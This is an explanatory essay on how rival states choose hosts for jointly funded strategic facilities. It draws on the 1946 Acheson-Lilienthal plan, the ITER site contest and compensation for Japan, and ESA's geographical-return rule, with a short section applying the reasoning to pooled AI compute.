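# Allocating host sites for shared strategic facilities among rival states

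## What a host gains and why rivals contest it

States sometimes jointly build facilities that none of them wants to build alone, such as a particle accelerator, a fusion reactor, or a plant that enriches uranium for nuclear fuel. A *shared facility* is one that several states pay for and govern together. The *host* is the member state on whose territory it stands, and every other member is a non-host. A few projects have two or three sites, but there are usually fewer sites than members, largely because one large facility costs less than several small ones. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, lists economies of scale among the attractions of joint plants for smaller countries. Dividing a plant into a separate site for each owner would lose most of that saving.

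The members therefore have to choose a host, and the choice can delay a project that all of them want. Hosting gives a state spending and jobs, know-how, legal jurisdiction, and physical control. These benefits are worth considering separately because a state that loses the site can get some of them by other means but has very few ways to replace the others.

### The four gains

The most obvious gains for a host are spending and jobs. Every member pays for construction, but the building work takes place in the host state, and the staff who later run the facility live nearby. Much of the running cost also goes into the host's economy through wages, electricity and repairs.

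The host also gains know-how. Its firms learn to make and repair unusual equipment, and its universities train the technicians. The IAEA group listed industrial, technological and scientific spin-offs among the reasons states had wanted their own enrichment and reprocessing plants (reprocessing recovers plutonium and uranium from used fuel). It also listed prestige, which is hard to price but clearly matters to governments.

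The host also gains legal jurisdiction, a less visible benefit. Its law applies on the site unless a treaty sets it aside. Its officials issue visas, its regulators can close a building, and its courts hear disputes. Members can limit these powers through a *host agreement*, the treaty between a host and the facility's organisation that fixes immunities, access and applicable law. The IAEA group explained that national legislation is a weak substitute because, without a binding international agreement, the state that passed the law can repeal or change it.

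The host also has an advantage in physical control because only its police and soldiers are nearby. *Seizure* means that a host takes physical control of a shared facility against the other members' will. The IAEA group called the nuclear version "breakout". In its example, the host expels the multinational staff, withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (which also ends its inspection agreement), and then runs the plant alone.

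A non-host may fear that the host will use the facility against it or shut it out. The IAEA group worried about the second possibility when it discussed a reserve of nuclear fuel that existing suppliers would keep, because the material would sit in the countries that potential customers trusted least.

### What members can share and what they cannot

The financial gains from hosting are easy to share across borders, because members can pay a losing bidder or give contracts to its firms. Know-how takes longer to share, but a non-host's engineers can work at the site and then return home, and its factories can build components. Members can also share some of the prestige by giving other states senior posts and sometimes a second, smaller facility.

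Members may not want to share the know-how behind a sensitive technology at all. The IAEA group treated the spread of enrichment technology as a danger separate from breakout. Eurodif, a French enrichment company with foreign co-owners, dealt with this by keeping enrichment in one country. The partners' financial share in the plant and its output gave them a supply of fuel, but they had no access to the technology and no part in running the plant, so they gave up the technical knowledge they might have gained.

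Jurisdiction and physical control are much harder to divide. A treaty can and should limit the host's legal powers, but in a dispute the guards at the site will still answer to the host. Payment may persuade a non-host to accept this danger, but no amount removes it, because the plant stays within reach of the host's army.

A contest over a laboratory differs from a contest over a strategic plant, one whose output would give its holder power over other states. A government that seized a particle accelerator would gain an expensive instrument but antagonize the physicists who know how to run it. Its neighbours would be angry, but no less safe. The losers in such a contest want a share of the money, jobs and credit, which negotiators can bargain over. With an enrichment plant, a non-host also has to consider what would happen if the agreement broke down, and a larger share of the contracts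 does not resolve that concern.

### The strategic balance of 1946

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946) was an early and unusually direct attempt to answer this question. It proposed that an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mines to the reactors that make bomb material. Five consultants to the US State Department wrote the report, which is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed them, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The Secretary of State published it as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

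International ownership did not solve the siting problem. The installations that had produced the first atomic bombs, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that other countries could rely for safety only on America's peaceful purposes or on secret programmes of their own. The new agency could not defend its plants against the host country, since a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". The report said the agency's charter would probably need a systematic plan of locations, so that "a strategic balance may be maintained among nations". A *strategic balance* here means a distribution of sites in which no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing the facilities on its soil.

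If one country seizes the plants and stockpiles inside its borders, other countries have similar ones inside theirs, so the seizure need not put them at a disadvantage. They would also know at once that something was wrong, without having to guess at motives, because under the plan no state could lawfully run such a plant for any purpose. The consultants estimated that a year or more would pass between a seizure and the production of enough weapons to influence a war, which would give other countries time to respond. To lengthen that interval, they wanted small stockpiles, plants designed to be as safe as possible, and "denatured" fuel, which is treated so that it can't readily be used in a bomb.

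The argument depends on the delay as much as on the distribution. If a seized plant could produce a decisive weapon within a week, the state that moved first might win even if every rival had an identical plant. Part of the delay was also illusory. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the kind of denaturing the consultants had in mind is not technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was.

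States with equal plants may not be equally able to use them. In its chapter on the transition to international control, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats knowledge and physical facilities as separate parts of the American monopoly and predicts that both will fade, at different speeds. People can pass on theory by word of mouth, but they gain practical skill only by doing the work. A country that hosts a plant but has no people of its own able to run it would therefore gain little security from it.

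The reactors would give off large amounts of usable energy, so choosing where to put them was an economic question as well as a security one. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* asked how to put plants where people most needed the power without making any nation fear the plants in another. For dangerous plants, it let security decide which countries would host. Each host could then pick the site within its borders that best suited its economy, and the agency would hand over the electricity at the plant's connection to the grid. For power reactors it considered safe, the report accepted ordinary economics and suggested that interested nations might bid. Countries rich in coal or water power would offer little, and countries short of fuel would offer more.

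*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* specified neither the host countries nor the number of plants. Its summary left the principles of location and the fair division of costs and benefits to a later convention or charter. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took an altered version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the negotiations with the Soviet Union had failed by the end of the year, and no charter was adopted. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined, given the two powers' mutual mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The failure is therefore a poor test of the siting scheme.

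The later debates show where the scheme was vulnerable. By 1949 most of the powers negotiating at the United Nations backed a plan for a treaty that would set quotas for distributing dangerous facilities. According to the British summary in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949), states would also have no right to make decisions affecting security about such facilities on their own territory. The plan tried to remove the host's jurisdiction as well as balance its physical control.

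The Canadian delegate said that nuclear fuel production should not exceed the needs of plants actually operating. The Soviet delegate, J. A. Malik, objected that he had heard of no such plants in Britain, Canada or France, and concluded that the American plants would monopolise production. Both sides were producing plenty of propaganda by then, but a rule that allocates capacity according to present need does favour whoever already has the plants.

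The transition raised the same difficulty. In 1946 the consultants had reassured American readers that plants would remain in the United States throughout the changeover, so the country would be well placed if the plan collapsed. A Soviet reader could take no comfort from this, because a balance promised for the end of a long process leaves the present host ahead until then.

The IAEA expert group of 2005, by contrast, saw a benefit in using joint plants to concentrate sensitive work at fewer sites, which would reduce the opportunities for theft. It worried more about the technology reaching states that did not yet have it, whereas the consultants of 1946 worried mainly about a powerful state that could exploit a plant at once. Both worries are reasonable, but no siting plan fully addresses both, because each extra site that evens out the balance between states is another place from which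 material or knowledge can leak.

### Computing for advanced AI

The same questions arise over AI compute, the processing capacity that developers use to build and run AI models. This capacity comes from specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data centre links and cools thousands of these chips, and the largest can draw as much electricity as a city. During a training run, which may last for weeks or months, the chips process a vast amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The weights "encode the core intelligence of an AI system", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

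Pooled AI compute means data centres that several states fund and govern together. States might pool it for the same reason they pool particle accelerators: a site large enough to matter costs more than many of them can afford. Some may also dislike depending on a foreign company for access. Rivals could have a further motive, since joint control of a data centre would let each see what the other was training. The Carnegie Endowment has described a quite different approach, which aims to keep physical control of the means of developing and deploying the most advanced AI with the United States and its trusted partners. Such control is the fourth gain from hosting.

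The 1946 reasoning applies only partly to data centres. A thief can copy a file of model weights and leave the original in place, so the clear warning that the consultants counted on might never come. A host that took over a working data centre would have little to convert. With access credentials, electricity and competent staff, it could probably start its own work in far less than a year. Technical locks might slow it down, but a balance of sites would then depend on those locks.

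### Ways of settling the question

States have five main ways of deciding who hosts, and these affect different gains from hosting. Two of them deal with money and know-how but don't change the host's physical control of the facility. In the first, members compensate the loser with money, contracts, posts or another facility, as happened when the European Union and Japan both wanted the ITER fusion reactor. In the second, members share out the work in proportion to payment, so that a member's firms win contracts wherever the site is. The European Space Agency has long used a rule of this kind.

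Dividing the facility among several hosts changes the hold that any one host has over it. This method is the closest to the 1946 plan, but it requires duplicate buildings and staff. A vote, lottery or auction can end a deadlock over which state hosts the facility, but the winner gains the same hold over it that any other host would have had. The members can also put the facility in a neutral or third country outside their rivalry. That country could still seize it, but would have less reason to do so.

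Most of the precedents involve allies or states on tolerable terms. Urenco, the other well-known joint enrichment company, is British, Dutch and German. ITER includes the United States, Russia and China, but seizing an experimental fusion reactor would not enable any of them to win a war. The 1946 plan was meant for states that thought they might one day fight each other, and it was never carried out. The methods that worked may therefore have done so because they were well designed, or because no member seriously expected a seizure.

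## Compensating the state that loses: the ITER site contest

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache, in southern France. Magnets will confine a very hot gas inside a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak while light atoms in the gas fuse and release energy. The European Commission (2004) expected about 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times the power put into the gas. Seven members pay for the project: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community.

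From December 2003 to June 2005, the ITER members, which did not yet include India, could not agree on where to build the reactor. Europe and Japan both wanted to host it. Japan eventually gave up its bid in exchange for a compensation package. The two sides published the main terms in a short paper, so it is possible to work out fairly exactly what Japan received.

### Europe's own contest

Europe had two candidates of its own. France offered Cadarache, which already had a large nuclear research centre, and Spain offered Vandellòs, beside a nuclear power plant on the Catalan coast. The European Commission asked a panel of experts to compare them. The ITER Site Analysis Group (2003) found no significant difference in geology, transport, industry or licensing. Cadarache had staff who already ran a tokamak, which would help if technical problems came up during construction, but Vandellòs would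 be cheaper.

A study for the French government estimated that building in Spain would save €34 million on the host's own part of the construction, while one for the Spanish government estimated €274 million. The group thought neither figure was likely to be correct. Spain promised new money, and its parliament had endorsed the bid by 284 votes to 5. France planned to close its existing tokamak and find savings elsewhere in its research budget, with regional governments covering half of the national share.

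In November 2003 the EU's research ministers unanimously chose Cadarache and agreed to put the body that would manage Europe's contribution in Spain. The Italian presidency and the Commission had worked hard to avoid a divisive vote, according to *Council reaches a unanimous decision on Europe's ITER candidate site*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. That body, now called Fusion for Energy and based in Barcelona, buys the components that Europe owes to ITER. Spain therefore got a lasting institution with a large budget in place of the reactor. Japan later accepted the same kind of trade but received much more in return.

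### The split at Reston

Japan also offered a site at Rokkasho, in the north of its main island, and Canada offered one at Clarington. Canada withdrew in December 2003, which left Cadarache and Rokkasho. Money was not the obstacle, since delegates in Vienna had found enough pledges early that month to cover the costs at either site, according to the ITER Parties' *Common Message from Preparatory Meeting for the Ministerial Meeting for ITER* (2003).

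Ministers met at Reston, outside Washington, on 20 December 2003 and split three to three. China and Russia favoured Europe's site, while the United States and South Korea favoured Japan's, according to unofficial reports in *ITER Site Decision Delayed* (2003). The decision required consensus, but both camps still tried to win over one more member, as the ITER Organization's *20 years ago, the ITER site decision* recounts. Even a four-to-two majority would have been awkward, since the two losers could have left the project and taken their money and factories.

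The ministers called both sites excellent but asked France for more information, mostly about transport, and Japan for more about earthquakes, according to *ITER Update* (2004). Some of the components are enormous, and Cadarache is about 95 kilometres from a seaport. Rokkasho is next to a port, but it has moderate seismic activity, snowy winters and nuclear reprocessing plants nearby. One European researcher quoted in Science's *Compromise Deal Hinges on a Graceful Runner-Up* (2004) said he would not take his family to Rokkasho.

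None of these objections was decisive. Both sites had passed a joint technical evaluation. The newsletter that carried the IAEA's *Common Message from Second Preparatory Meeting for Ministerial Meeting for ITER* (2004) also reported that the reactor building would probably need seismic isolation at either site, and that the design with isolation was acceptable in first analyses. The ITER Site Analysis Group had already judged transport to Cadarache unlikely to be a major risk, though this European panel was comparing Cadarache only with Vandellòs.

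Because the sites differed little on technical grounds, people looked for political motives. In January 2004 the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, said in Tokyo that Rokkasho was the better site because ships could deliver large equipment there. According to New Scientist (2004), critics alleged that Washington wanted to punish France for opposing the war in Iraq, or to enlist Japan's help with an expensive particle accelerator. Neither motive was proved, but the suspicion made further technical study less useful, because each camp could treat the other's engineering arguments as a cover for political ones.

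### Why higher bids did not help

The two candidates tried to outbid each other. By February 2004 each had promised to pay 48% of ITER's construction budget if it became the host. In June both offered nearly half of the reactor's cost plus half the cost of a separate laboratory for testing reactor materials. The bids matched, so they gave the other members no reason to change sides.

The physicist Barry Barish, who was helping to plan a future international collider, explained the impasse in Physics Today's *ITER Impasse Illustrates Challenge of Site Selection* (2004). He said the ITER members had agreed on everything else first, and "there are not very many things left to negotiate". He contrasted this with the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. The United States had chosen a site in Texas before it looked for foreign partners, who then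 had little reason to join. Barish wanted the next project to choose its site while there were still other benefits to trade.

ITER's negotiators had to create new things to trade. At Reston the ministers had asked for a study of a "broader approach" to fusion, meaning a group of smaller facilities that a commercial reactor programme would need anyway. These could include a materials laboratory, a second, smaller tokamak, and a centre for running ITER experiments remotely. For most of 2004 each side urged the other to take these facilities. European officials told the journal Science that Rokkasho would be perfect for the materials laboratory, which needed far fewer staff than ITER. Satoru Ohtake, of Japan's education ministry, was willing to split up the project as long as Japan got the ITER tokamak.

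By the autumn Europe had proposed specific terms. Europe would pay 58% of the construction cost, Japan 18% and the other four members 10% each, for a total of 116%. The extra 16% would pay for fusion facilities in Japan, and Japanese firms would get more contracts than an 18% contribution would normally bring. *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (Physics Today, 2005) described the offer and quoted an observer who thought Europe had made "a serious tactical error" in assuming that Japan would back out.

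### The threat to build without Japan

In November 2004 the European Commission tried to apply pressure by asking member governments for a new negotiating mandate. Under it, Europe would build ITER in "the broadest possible partnership" if the six parties could not agree on Cadarache. Ministers approved the mandate on 26 November (Butler 2004, *Europe prepares to go for fusion alone*). In practice this meant building with China and Russia, which already supported the French site.

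The threat was financially plausible. If Europe paid 50% of the construction cost and China and Russia paid 10% each, 30% would remain unfunded, or about €1.4 billion of the €4.57 billion the Commission then estimated. France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland had offered to raise their contributions. Even so, Europe's chief negotiator, Achilleas Mitsos, told Physics Today, "It will be a failure if Japan does not participate."

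Ohtake rejected the move at once. "If they think this will put pressure on us, they are wrong," he told Butler. Twenty years later, the ITER Organization credited the proposal with a sobering effect. Both accounts come from interested parties. Japan conceded seven months after Ohtake's rejection, but it had also obtained definite terms by then, so the sequence of events can't show whether the threat or the offer mattered more.

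### Agreeing on the roles before the site

The talks succeeded after the two sides agreed to define the roles of host and loser before deciding who would fill them. Japan had proposed in writing in September 2004 what each should receive. Ohtake complained that Europe would not discuss the roles separately from the choice of host, but by the spring it was willing to. On 5 May 2005 the two sides completed a Joint Paper, *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (European Union and Japan, 2005). It describes the rights and duties of "the Host" and "the non-Host" without assigning either role. Here "the non-Host" means only the loser of the two-way contest, not the other four members.

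Settling the terms of both roles before assigning them works like having one person cut a cake and the other choose a slice. Negotiators who might end up in either role have a reason to make both acceptable. In this case, they probably had little doubt about which role each side would get. A French minister immediately announced that the agreement "could lead Japan to decide not to be the host country". A senior Japanese official denied that his government had ever signalled an intent to concede, and the government considered a diplomatic protest, according to CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting*.

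Neutral wording also let Japanese officials bargain hard over the loser's terms without admitting that they expected to lose, and this was perhaps its more important use. If they had asked for the same terms in exchange for withdrawing, Europe would have learned that Japan was willing to give up Rokkasho, and the politicians who had championed the site would have had to defend that at home before any deal existed.

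The six parties settled the site in Moscow on 28 June 2005. Their *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (2005) placed the reactor at Cadarache and made Euratom the Host and Japan the non-Host. Yasuo Shimomura, who led the international ITER team, said Japan conceded because it "really wants to promote ITER" and feared the harm from further delay, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005).

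### What Japan received

Under the first clauses of the Joint Paper, the Host pays half of the estimated construction cost and also prepares the site at its own expense. The non-Host pays 10%, the same as every other party. Members supply most of this as *in-kind contributions*, meaning components, staff or services instead of cash.

The host then gives up some of the work that its payment would normally have secured. It uses part of its 50% share to buy components worth 10% of all ITER procurement from industry in Japan, the non-Host, and it also gives Japan a tenth of all staff posts. Japan therefore pays for 10% of the project and supplies 20% of the components.

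| Party | Share of cost | Share of components | Components ÷ cost | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host (Euratom) | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Non-Host (Japan) | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 20% |
| Each of the other four | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |

The fourth column, like the European Space Agency's return coefficient, shows a member's share of contracts divided by its share of contributions. Japan's ratio was 2.0, but it gained less than the full value of the extra contracts, which were worth at most about €460 million at the 2004 estimate, because Japanese firms still had to make the parts. Japan gained jobs, profit and experience. The two sides were to choose the transferred components together, following Japan's wishes as long as the project ran smoothly, so Japan could ask for the work that would teach its engineers the most.

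Europe's 0.8 also leaves out what Europe earned from hosting the site. France expected the project to inject €24 billion into the local economy over 30 years, according to CORDIS's *Decision on ITER postponed until February at the earliest*. That is hard to believe, since the Commission put the total cost of building and running ITER for 35 years at about €10 billion. The figure can only be right if it counts each euro several times as it passes from one local business to another. Even a lower estimate would mean a large benefit that the procurement shares do not show.

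Under the next clauses, the host would support a suitably qualified candidate from the non-host for Director-General, the head of the organisation. Some headquarters functions, including "a significant number" of the governing council's meetings, would take place in the non-host's territory. The host also had to accept a voting system that would prevent it from dominating the council.

The non-Host would also get the Broader Approach, a joint programme of fusion research. Each side would contribute €339 million, all of it to be spent in the non-Host's territory. The non-Host would choose the projects, mostly from an agreed list. As the non-Host, Japan thus got €678 million of research facilities for half the price. Each side's contribution was almost the same as under the autumn 2004 terms, when Europe and Japan would each have paid an extra 8% of the construction cost, or about €366 million.

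Official documents give different yen values for the €339 million commitment. The Joint Paper gives ¥49 billion, while the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) gives ¥46 billion. The treaty that put the programme into effect, the *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community*, gives no total and refers to a separate declaration for the contributions. A footnote to the Joint Paper fixes the amounts at their equivalent values on 5 May 2005, when the euro was worth about 136 yen. At that rate, €339 million is about ¥46 billion, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.

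The last clause concerns DEMO, a demonstration power plant that would follow ITER. If states built DEMO as an international project, ITER's host would support the non-Host's bid to host it. This promise required nothing of Europe in 2005, and its value to Japan depended on a decision decades away.

Nearly everything in Japan's compensation package addressed spending, know-how or prestige. Europe paid its entire share of the package itself, and the four other members neither contributed nor gained. The United States and South Korea had backed Rokkasho for eighteen months and received nothing for switching, which suggests that they cared less about the site than about supporting Japan.

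### How the members restrained the host

India joined in December 2005. Under the final terms, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)240* (2006), Euratom pays 5/11 of the construction cost, or about 45%, and each of the six other members pays 1/11, or about 9%. The members could unanimously call up a reserve equal to a tenth of the original estimate and share it in the same proportions. With the reserve, the total would be 1.1 times the estimate, so Euratom would pay exactly half of the original estimate (5/11 × 1.1) and each other member a tenth. India's contribution therefore allowed for a reserve without raising the other members' payments above what they had agreed in Moscow.

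Euratom, the host, has a smaller share of the votes on the ITER Council than of the project's costs. During construction it has three of the nine votes, and each of the other six members has one. A decision needs six votes, so the other members can outvote Euratom if they all agree. Euratom needs one ally to block a decision and three to pass one.

Euratom's position as host weakens further once the reactor is running. It will then have 6 votes out of 20, Japan and the United States 3 each, and the remaining four members 2 each. A decision will need 11 votes from at least four members. Even if Japan sides with Euratom, the other five members will have 11 votes, enough to pass a decision, so Euratom will need two allies to block one.

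These votes count only when the members can't reach consensus, and the largest questions require unanimity. Those questions include the choice of Director-General, the total budget, changes in cost shares and the admission of new members, according to the treaty text annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Every member, including Euratom, can veto these decisions.

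France has a different kind of power as host, because ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing, radiation, the environment and protection from malicious acts. The organisation's diplomatic immunities do not weaken that duty. Council decisions on these subjects need Euratom's agreement. If the French nuclear regulator refuses a licence, the other six members cannot overrule it by voting.

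It would be hard to arrange this differently, because the people living near Cadarache need an accountable regulator. But "safety" covers a lot at a nuclear installation, and a host that wanted to obstruct the project could use it to do so in many ways. The members limited this risk in other ways. The host may not withdraw from the treaty, although any other member may after ten years. When experiments end, France takes over the reactor, along with a fund for dismantling it, and remains bound to use the technology only for peaceful purposes.

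For serious disputes, the treaty provides for consultation, mediation and any further procedure the parties agree on, but it does not require anyone to accept a court's ruling. This would have been very weak protection for members that feared a French seizure of the reactor. The members had little reason to fear one, so they could concentrate on preventing the host from running the project for its own benefit, which voting weights do reasonably well.

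### Which promises the parties kept

Europe supported a Japanese head for the organisation as promised, and Kaname Ikeda became its first Director-General. The promise did not reserve the post for Japan permanently, and the current holder, Pietro Barabaschi, is Italian. Japan still has senior people in the project. In June 2026 Eisuke Tada chaired the council and Yutaka Kamada was deputy director-general for science (ITER Organization, *Governance week*, 2026).

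The extra contracts also went ahead. Japan agreed to supply nine of the 18 large magnets that surround the chamber, according to CORDIS's *Signing of first procurement arrangement marks ITER project progress*, and Europe agreed to supply the other nine and a spare. Europe still seems to be paying its part. Fusion for Energy's *Single Programming Document 2025-2029* (2025) lists a "cash contribution to Japan" under a separate heading from the Broader Approach.

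The promise about council meetings has held up less well. The council met in Japan in its first years, but the treaty makes the headquarters the normal venue. By 2025 the council was meeting regularly in France each June and November, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council*. The Joint Paper promised Japan only "a significant number" of meetings, which was too vague to enforce. The DEMO promise remains untested because no international DEMO project has yet invited bids.

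Japan's largest gain came from the Broader Approach. The two governments signed the treaty in Tokyo in February 2007 and chose three projects. Two went to Rokkasho, which gave the region that had lost ITER its own fusion centre. One covers the design of the materials-testing laboratory and a working prototype of part of its accelerator. The other is a research centre with a supercomputer, a DEMO design group and facilities for taking part in ITER experiments remotely. The third, at Naka, rebuilt an existing Japanese tokamak as JT-60SA, a superconducting machine. Japan's national programme and the joint programme each get half of its experimental time.

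The treaty's design helped these promises survive. A steering committee with equal numbers from each side decides by consensus. Neither side could end the agreement alone during its first ten years unless one of them left ITER or ITER ended, so Europe could not easily take the reactor and abandon the compensation. Europe also provided most of the compensation as equipment, which becomes Japanese property once it arrives and passes inspection, with exceptions such as certain accelerator parts. If a later European government had regretted the deal, much of the equipment would already have been in Japan.

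The programme has outlasted its original term. In 2020 the two sides began a second phase to use what they had built, according to World Nuclear News' *Euratom signs fusion energy declaration with Japan*. JT-60SA produced its first plasma, the hot electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place, in 2023, and in mid-2026 Fusion for Energy expected its experiments to resume the following year. ITER has yet to produce any plasma, so Japan got a working machine from its compensation before Europe got one from hosting ITER.

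The package did not include the full materials-testing laboratory, the most prominent consolation prize in 2004. The Joint Paper allowed for "EVEDA and/or facility", where EVEDA is the design and testing stage, but the treaty covers only that stage. Politicians comparing the 2004 announcements with the 2007 projects could fairly call this a reduction, although the agreed sum would not have paid for a full laboratory as well as the other two projects.

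### ITER's cost and schedule

ITER is badly over budget and far behind schedule. When the parties agreed on the site, they expected construction to take about eight years and the reactor to start in the mid-2010s. By November 2011 the council was aiming for first plasma in November 2019 and operation with full fusion fuel in March 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track*. The schedule proposed in June 2024 puts the first fusion operation, with deuterium alone, in 2035.

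When Europe and Japan were bargaining, the estimated construction cost was €4.57 billion. In *Europe And Japan Reaffirm Commitment To Collaboration*, Dalton (2020) described ITER as a €20 billion project. Inflation accounts for part of the difference, and the two figures may not cover the same things. Any total is uncertain because each member pays its own factories for the components it owes, whatever they turn out to cost.

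Recent progress has been better. In 2024 and 2025 the project was slightly ahead of schedule and below its planned spending, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025), although this is measured against the plan that managers had rewritten in 2024. Nuclear Engineering International reported that engineers lowered the fifth of the chamber's nine sections into place in May 2026 and positioned the sixth and last module of the central magnet in June.

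### Did dividing the work cause the delay?

Critics often say that ITER's members designed its supply chain to satisfy governments. More than 80% of the construction resources are in-kind contributions, which the members divided into about 90 packages. Each member buys what it owes through its own agency. The Director-General is responsible for the finished machine but does not hold most of the contracts. The council can't move a package to another member without the consent of those concerned.

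Dividing the manufacturing among members probably slows the project. A member whose factory is late pays the extra cost of its own part but not the cost of the idle time it causes everyone else. When Europe and Japan both make the same magnets, each has to set up its own production line and solve many of the same problems, and the magnets then have to fit together to very small tolerances. Dispersed work also exposes the project to disruptions in every member's territory. The 2011 earthquake in Japan threatened ITER's schedule, even though the reactor was in France, because Japan was making so many of its parts.

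The faults engineers found only partly support the charge. Slides by Becoulet, from the ITER Organization, list repairs to several sections of the chamber and the replacement of corroded pipes in a thermal shield as problems with first-of-a-kind components. A single buyer dealing with a single firm could also have received corroded pipes. It might have noticed sooner or changed supplier faster, but nobody has built a second ITER under one owner for comparison. The pandemic also caused part of the delay.

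Defenders reply that the project would not have existed without shared work, and the negotiating record mostly supports them. Governments joined to learn how to build fusion reactors, and many of them would have learned very little by paying cash to a central office that bought everything from the best supplier. The parties had also reached a consensus on how to divide the components before they settled the site, and under the Moscow declaration they were simply to follow it. The compensation package moved a further tenth of the work from Europe to Japan, which can hardly be the main cause of a delay of well over a decade.

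A smaller partnership of Europe, China and Russia would have had fewer suppliers to coordinate, but it would have started 30% short of its budget, and the reactor's cost then rose more than fourfold. More realistically, the members could have kept their shares of the work but assigned each type of component to only one member. Japan's 20% might have consisted of all the large magnets and fewer other parts. That would have removed some of the duplication, but Europe would have paid nearly half the cost of the reactor without learning to make its most valuable component.

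## Sharing the work in proportion to payment: juste retour in the European Space Agency

Japan's extra ITER contracts came from a negotiation over a single reactor. The European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1975, through which 23 member states develop rockets, satellites and space probes. It has a permanent rule for sharing out work, so its members don't have to negotiate from scratch each time. The rule, called *juste retour* or geographical return ("geo-return"), gives a member's firms contracts in proportion to what the member pays, so even a government that hosts no facilities knows roughly how much work its firms will get.

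### Calculating the return coefficient

The formula comes from *Annex V* to ESA's founding convention, and the Japanese space agency (JAXA) keeps a copy of the full text. A member's *return coefficient* is its percentage share of the value of all contracts awarded among the members, divided by its percentage share of the contributions. Ideally, every member's coefficient is 1. A state that pays 8% of the contributions and receives 6% of the weighted contract value has a coefficient of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

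Both percentages are shares of a fixed total, so one member's ratio can fall below 1 only if another's rises above it. In this example the other members pay 92% and receive 94%, an average ratio of about 1.02. They would barely notice a shortfall that is serious for the state concerned, which is a good reason to keep a formal account of it.

Contracts are weighted because firms learn more from some than from others. ESA's Council, where the member governments sit, sets factors that weight each contract by its technological interest, and a large contract can have several factors. As an example with invented factors, suppose ESA places contracts worth €1,000 million. Advanced equipment accounts for €600 million, which counts in full, and routine work accounts for €400 million, which counts at half. The weighted total is €800 million.

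If one state's firms win €16 million of the advanced work and €64 million of the routine work, they receive 8% of the money, but the weighted value of their contracts is 16 + 32 = €48 million, or 6% of the weighted total. If the state pays 8% of the contributions, the weighting lowers its coefficient from 1 to 0.75. ESA therefore can't easily satisfy a government by giving its firms building maintenance while the advanced engineering goes to other states' firms.

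The coefficient counts the price of a contract, not the cost of doing the work efficiently, so a firm that charges 20% too much improves its country's score.

### Mandatory and optional programmes

About 20% of what members pay goes to mandatory activities, mainly science, and each member's contribution to these depends on the size of its economy. About 80% goes to optional programmes such as rockets, Earth observation and telecommunications, according to ESA. Governments choose which optional programmes to join and how much to put in.

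ESA also manages projects for outside customers, such as the European Union, under separate agreements with their own rules on who gets the work. The EU supplied €2.0 billion of ESA's 2022 budget of about €7.2 billion, and national contributions supplied €4.6 billion, according to *The Draghi Report* (2024), a brief from the European Space Policy Institute in Vienna.

A state's share of the work must match its share of the funding in each programme separately, so too much work in one does not make up for too little in another. This protects a government that joined a radar programme so that its engineers could learn about radar, and that would not be content with a contract for rocket parts. It also makes the shares much harder to balance. With 23 members and ten programmes, there could be 230 balances to watch, and the best firm for a job may belong to a country that has already had its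 share.

### What happens to a state below the minimum

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter, adds up the results over time and reviews them formally every three years. The convention set the first lower limit at 0.8, and the Council may change the limit but never set it below that figure. To reach 0.8, the state that pays 8% would need 6.4% of the weighted contract value instead of 6%.

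If a review finds a member below the limit, the Director General must propose ways to correct the imbalance within a year under ESA's ordinary rules for placing contracts. If the imbalance persists after that year, the Director General makes new proposals in which correcting it takes precedence over those rules, so a firm's nationality can outweigh the usual reasons for choosing a contractor.

By the mid-1990s the Council had raised the limit to 0.96. ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997) recorded that Sweden and Switzerland were both below it at the end of 1996, with a combined deficit of 33 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro). Ministers decided to bring both countries up to 0.96 through special measures, paid for by the states with surpluses above 10 million ECU, each in proportion to its surplus.

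The 1997 meeting also guaranteed each member a return coefficient of at least 0.9 in the mandatory activities, with any deficit to be made up over the following three years. It closed the cumulative accounts that ESA and its predecessors had kept since 1972 and ordered new ones to start in January 2000. Without this fresh start, an imbalance from a satellite built in the 1970s could still have affected who built one thirty years later.

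More recently, European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* put the actual return for all members at between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years. This figure is probably the money members receive in contracts divided by the money they pay in, which would be below 1 because part of every contribution pays for ESA's own staff and buildings. It can't be the convention's coefficient, because the members cannot all be below their own average.

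### Deciding which country a firm belongs to

The accounts are accurate only if ESA assigns each firm to the right country. A large aerospace group with subsidiaries all over Europe could open a small office in a country that is owed work, win the contract there and do the engineering at home. Under the convention, a firm's nationality therefore depends on where it has its registered office, makes its decisions, does its research and will carry out the work. The Council decides doubtful cases.

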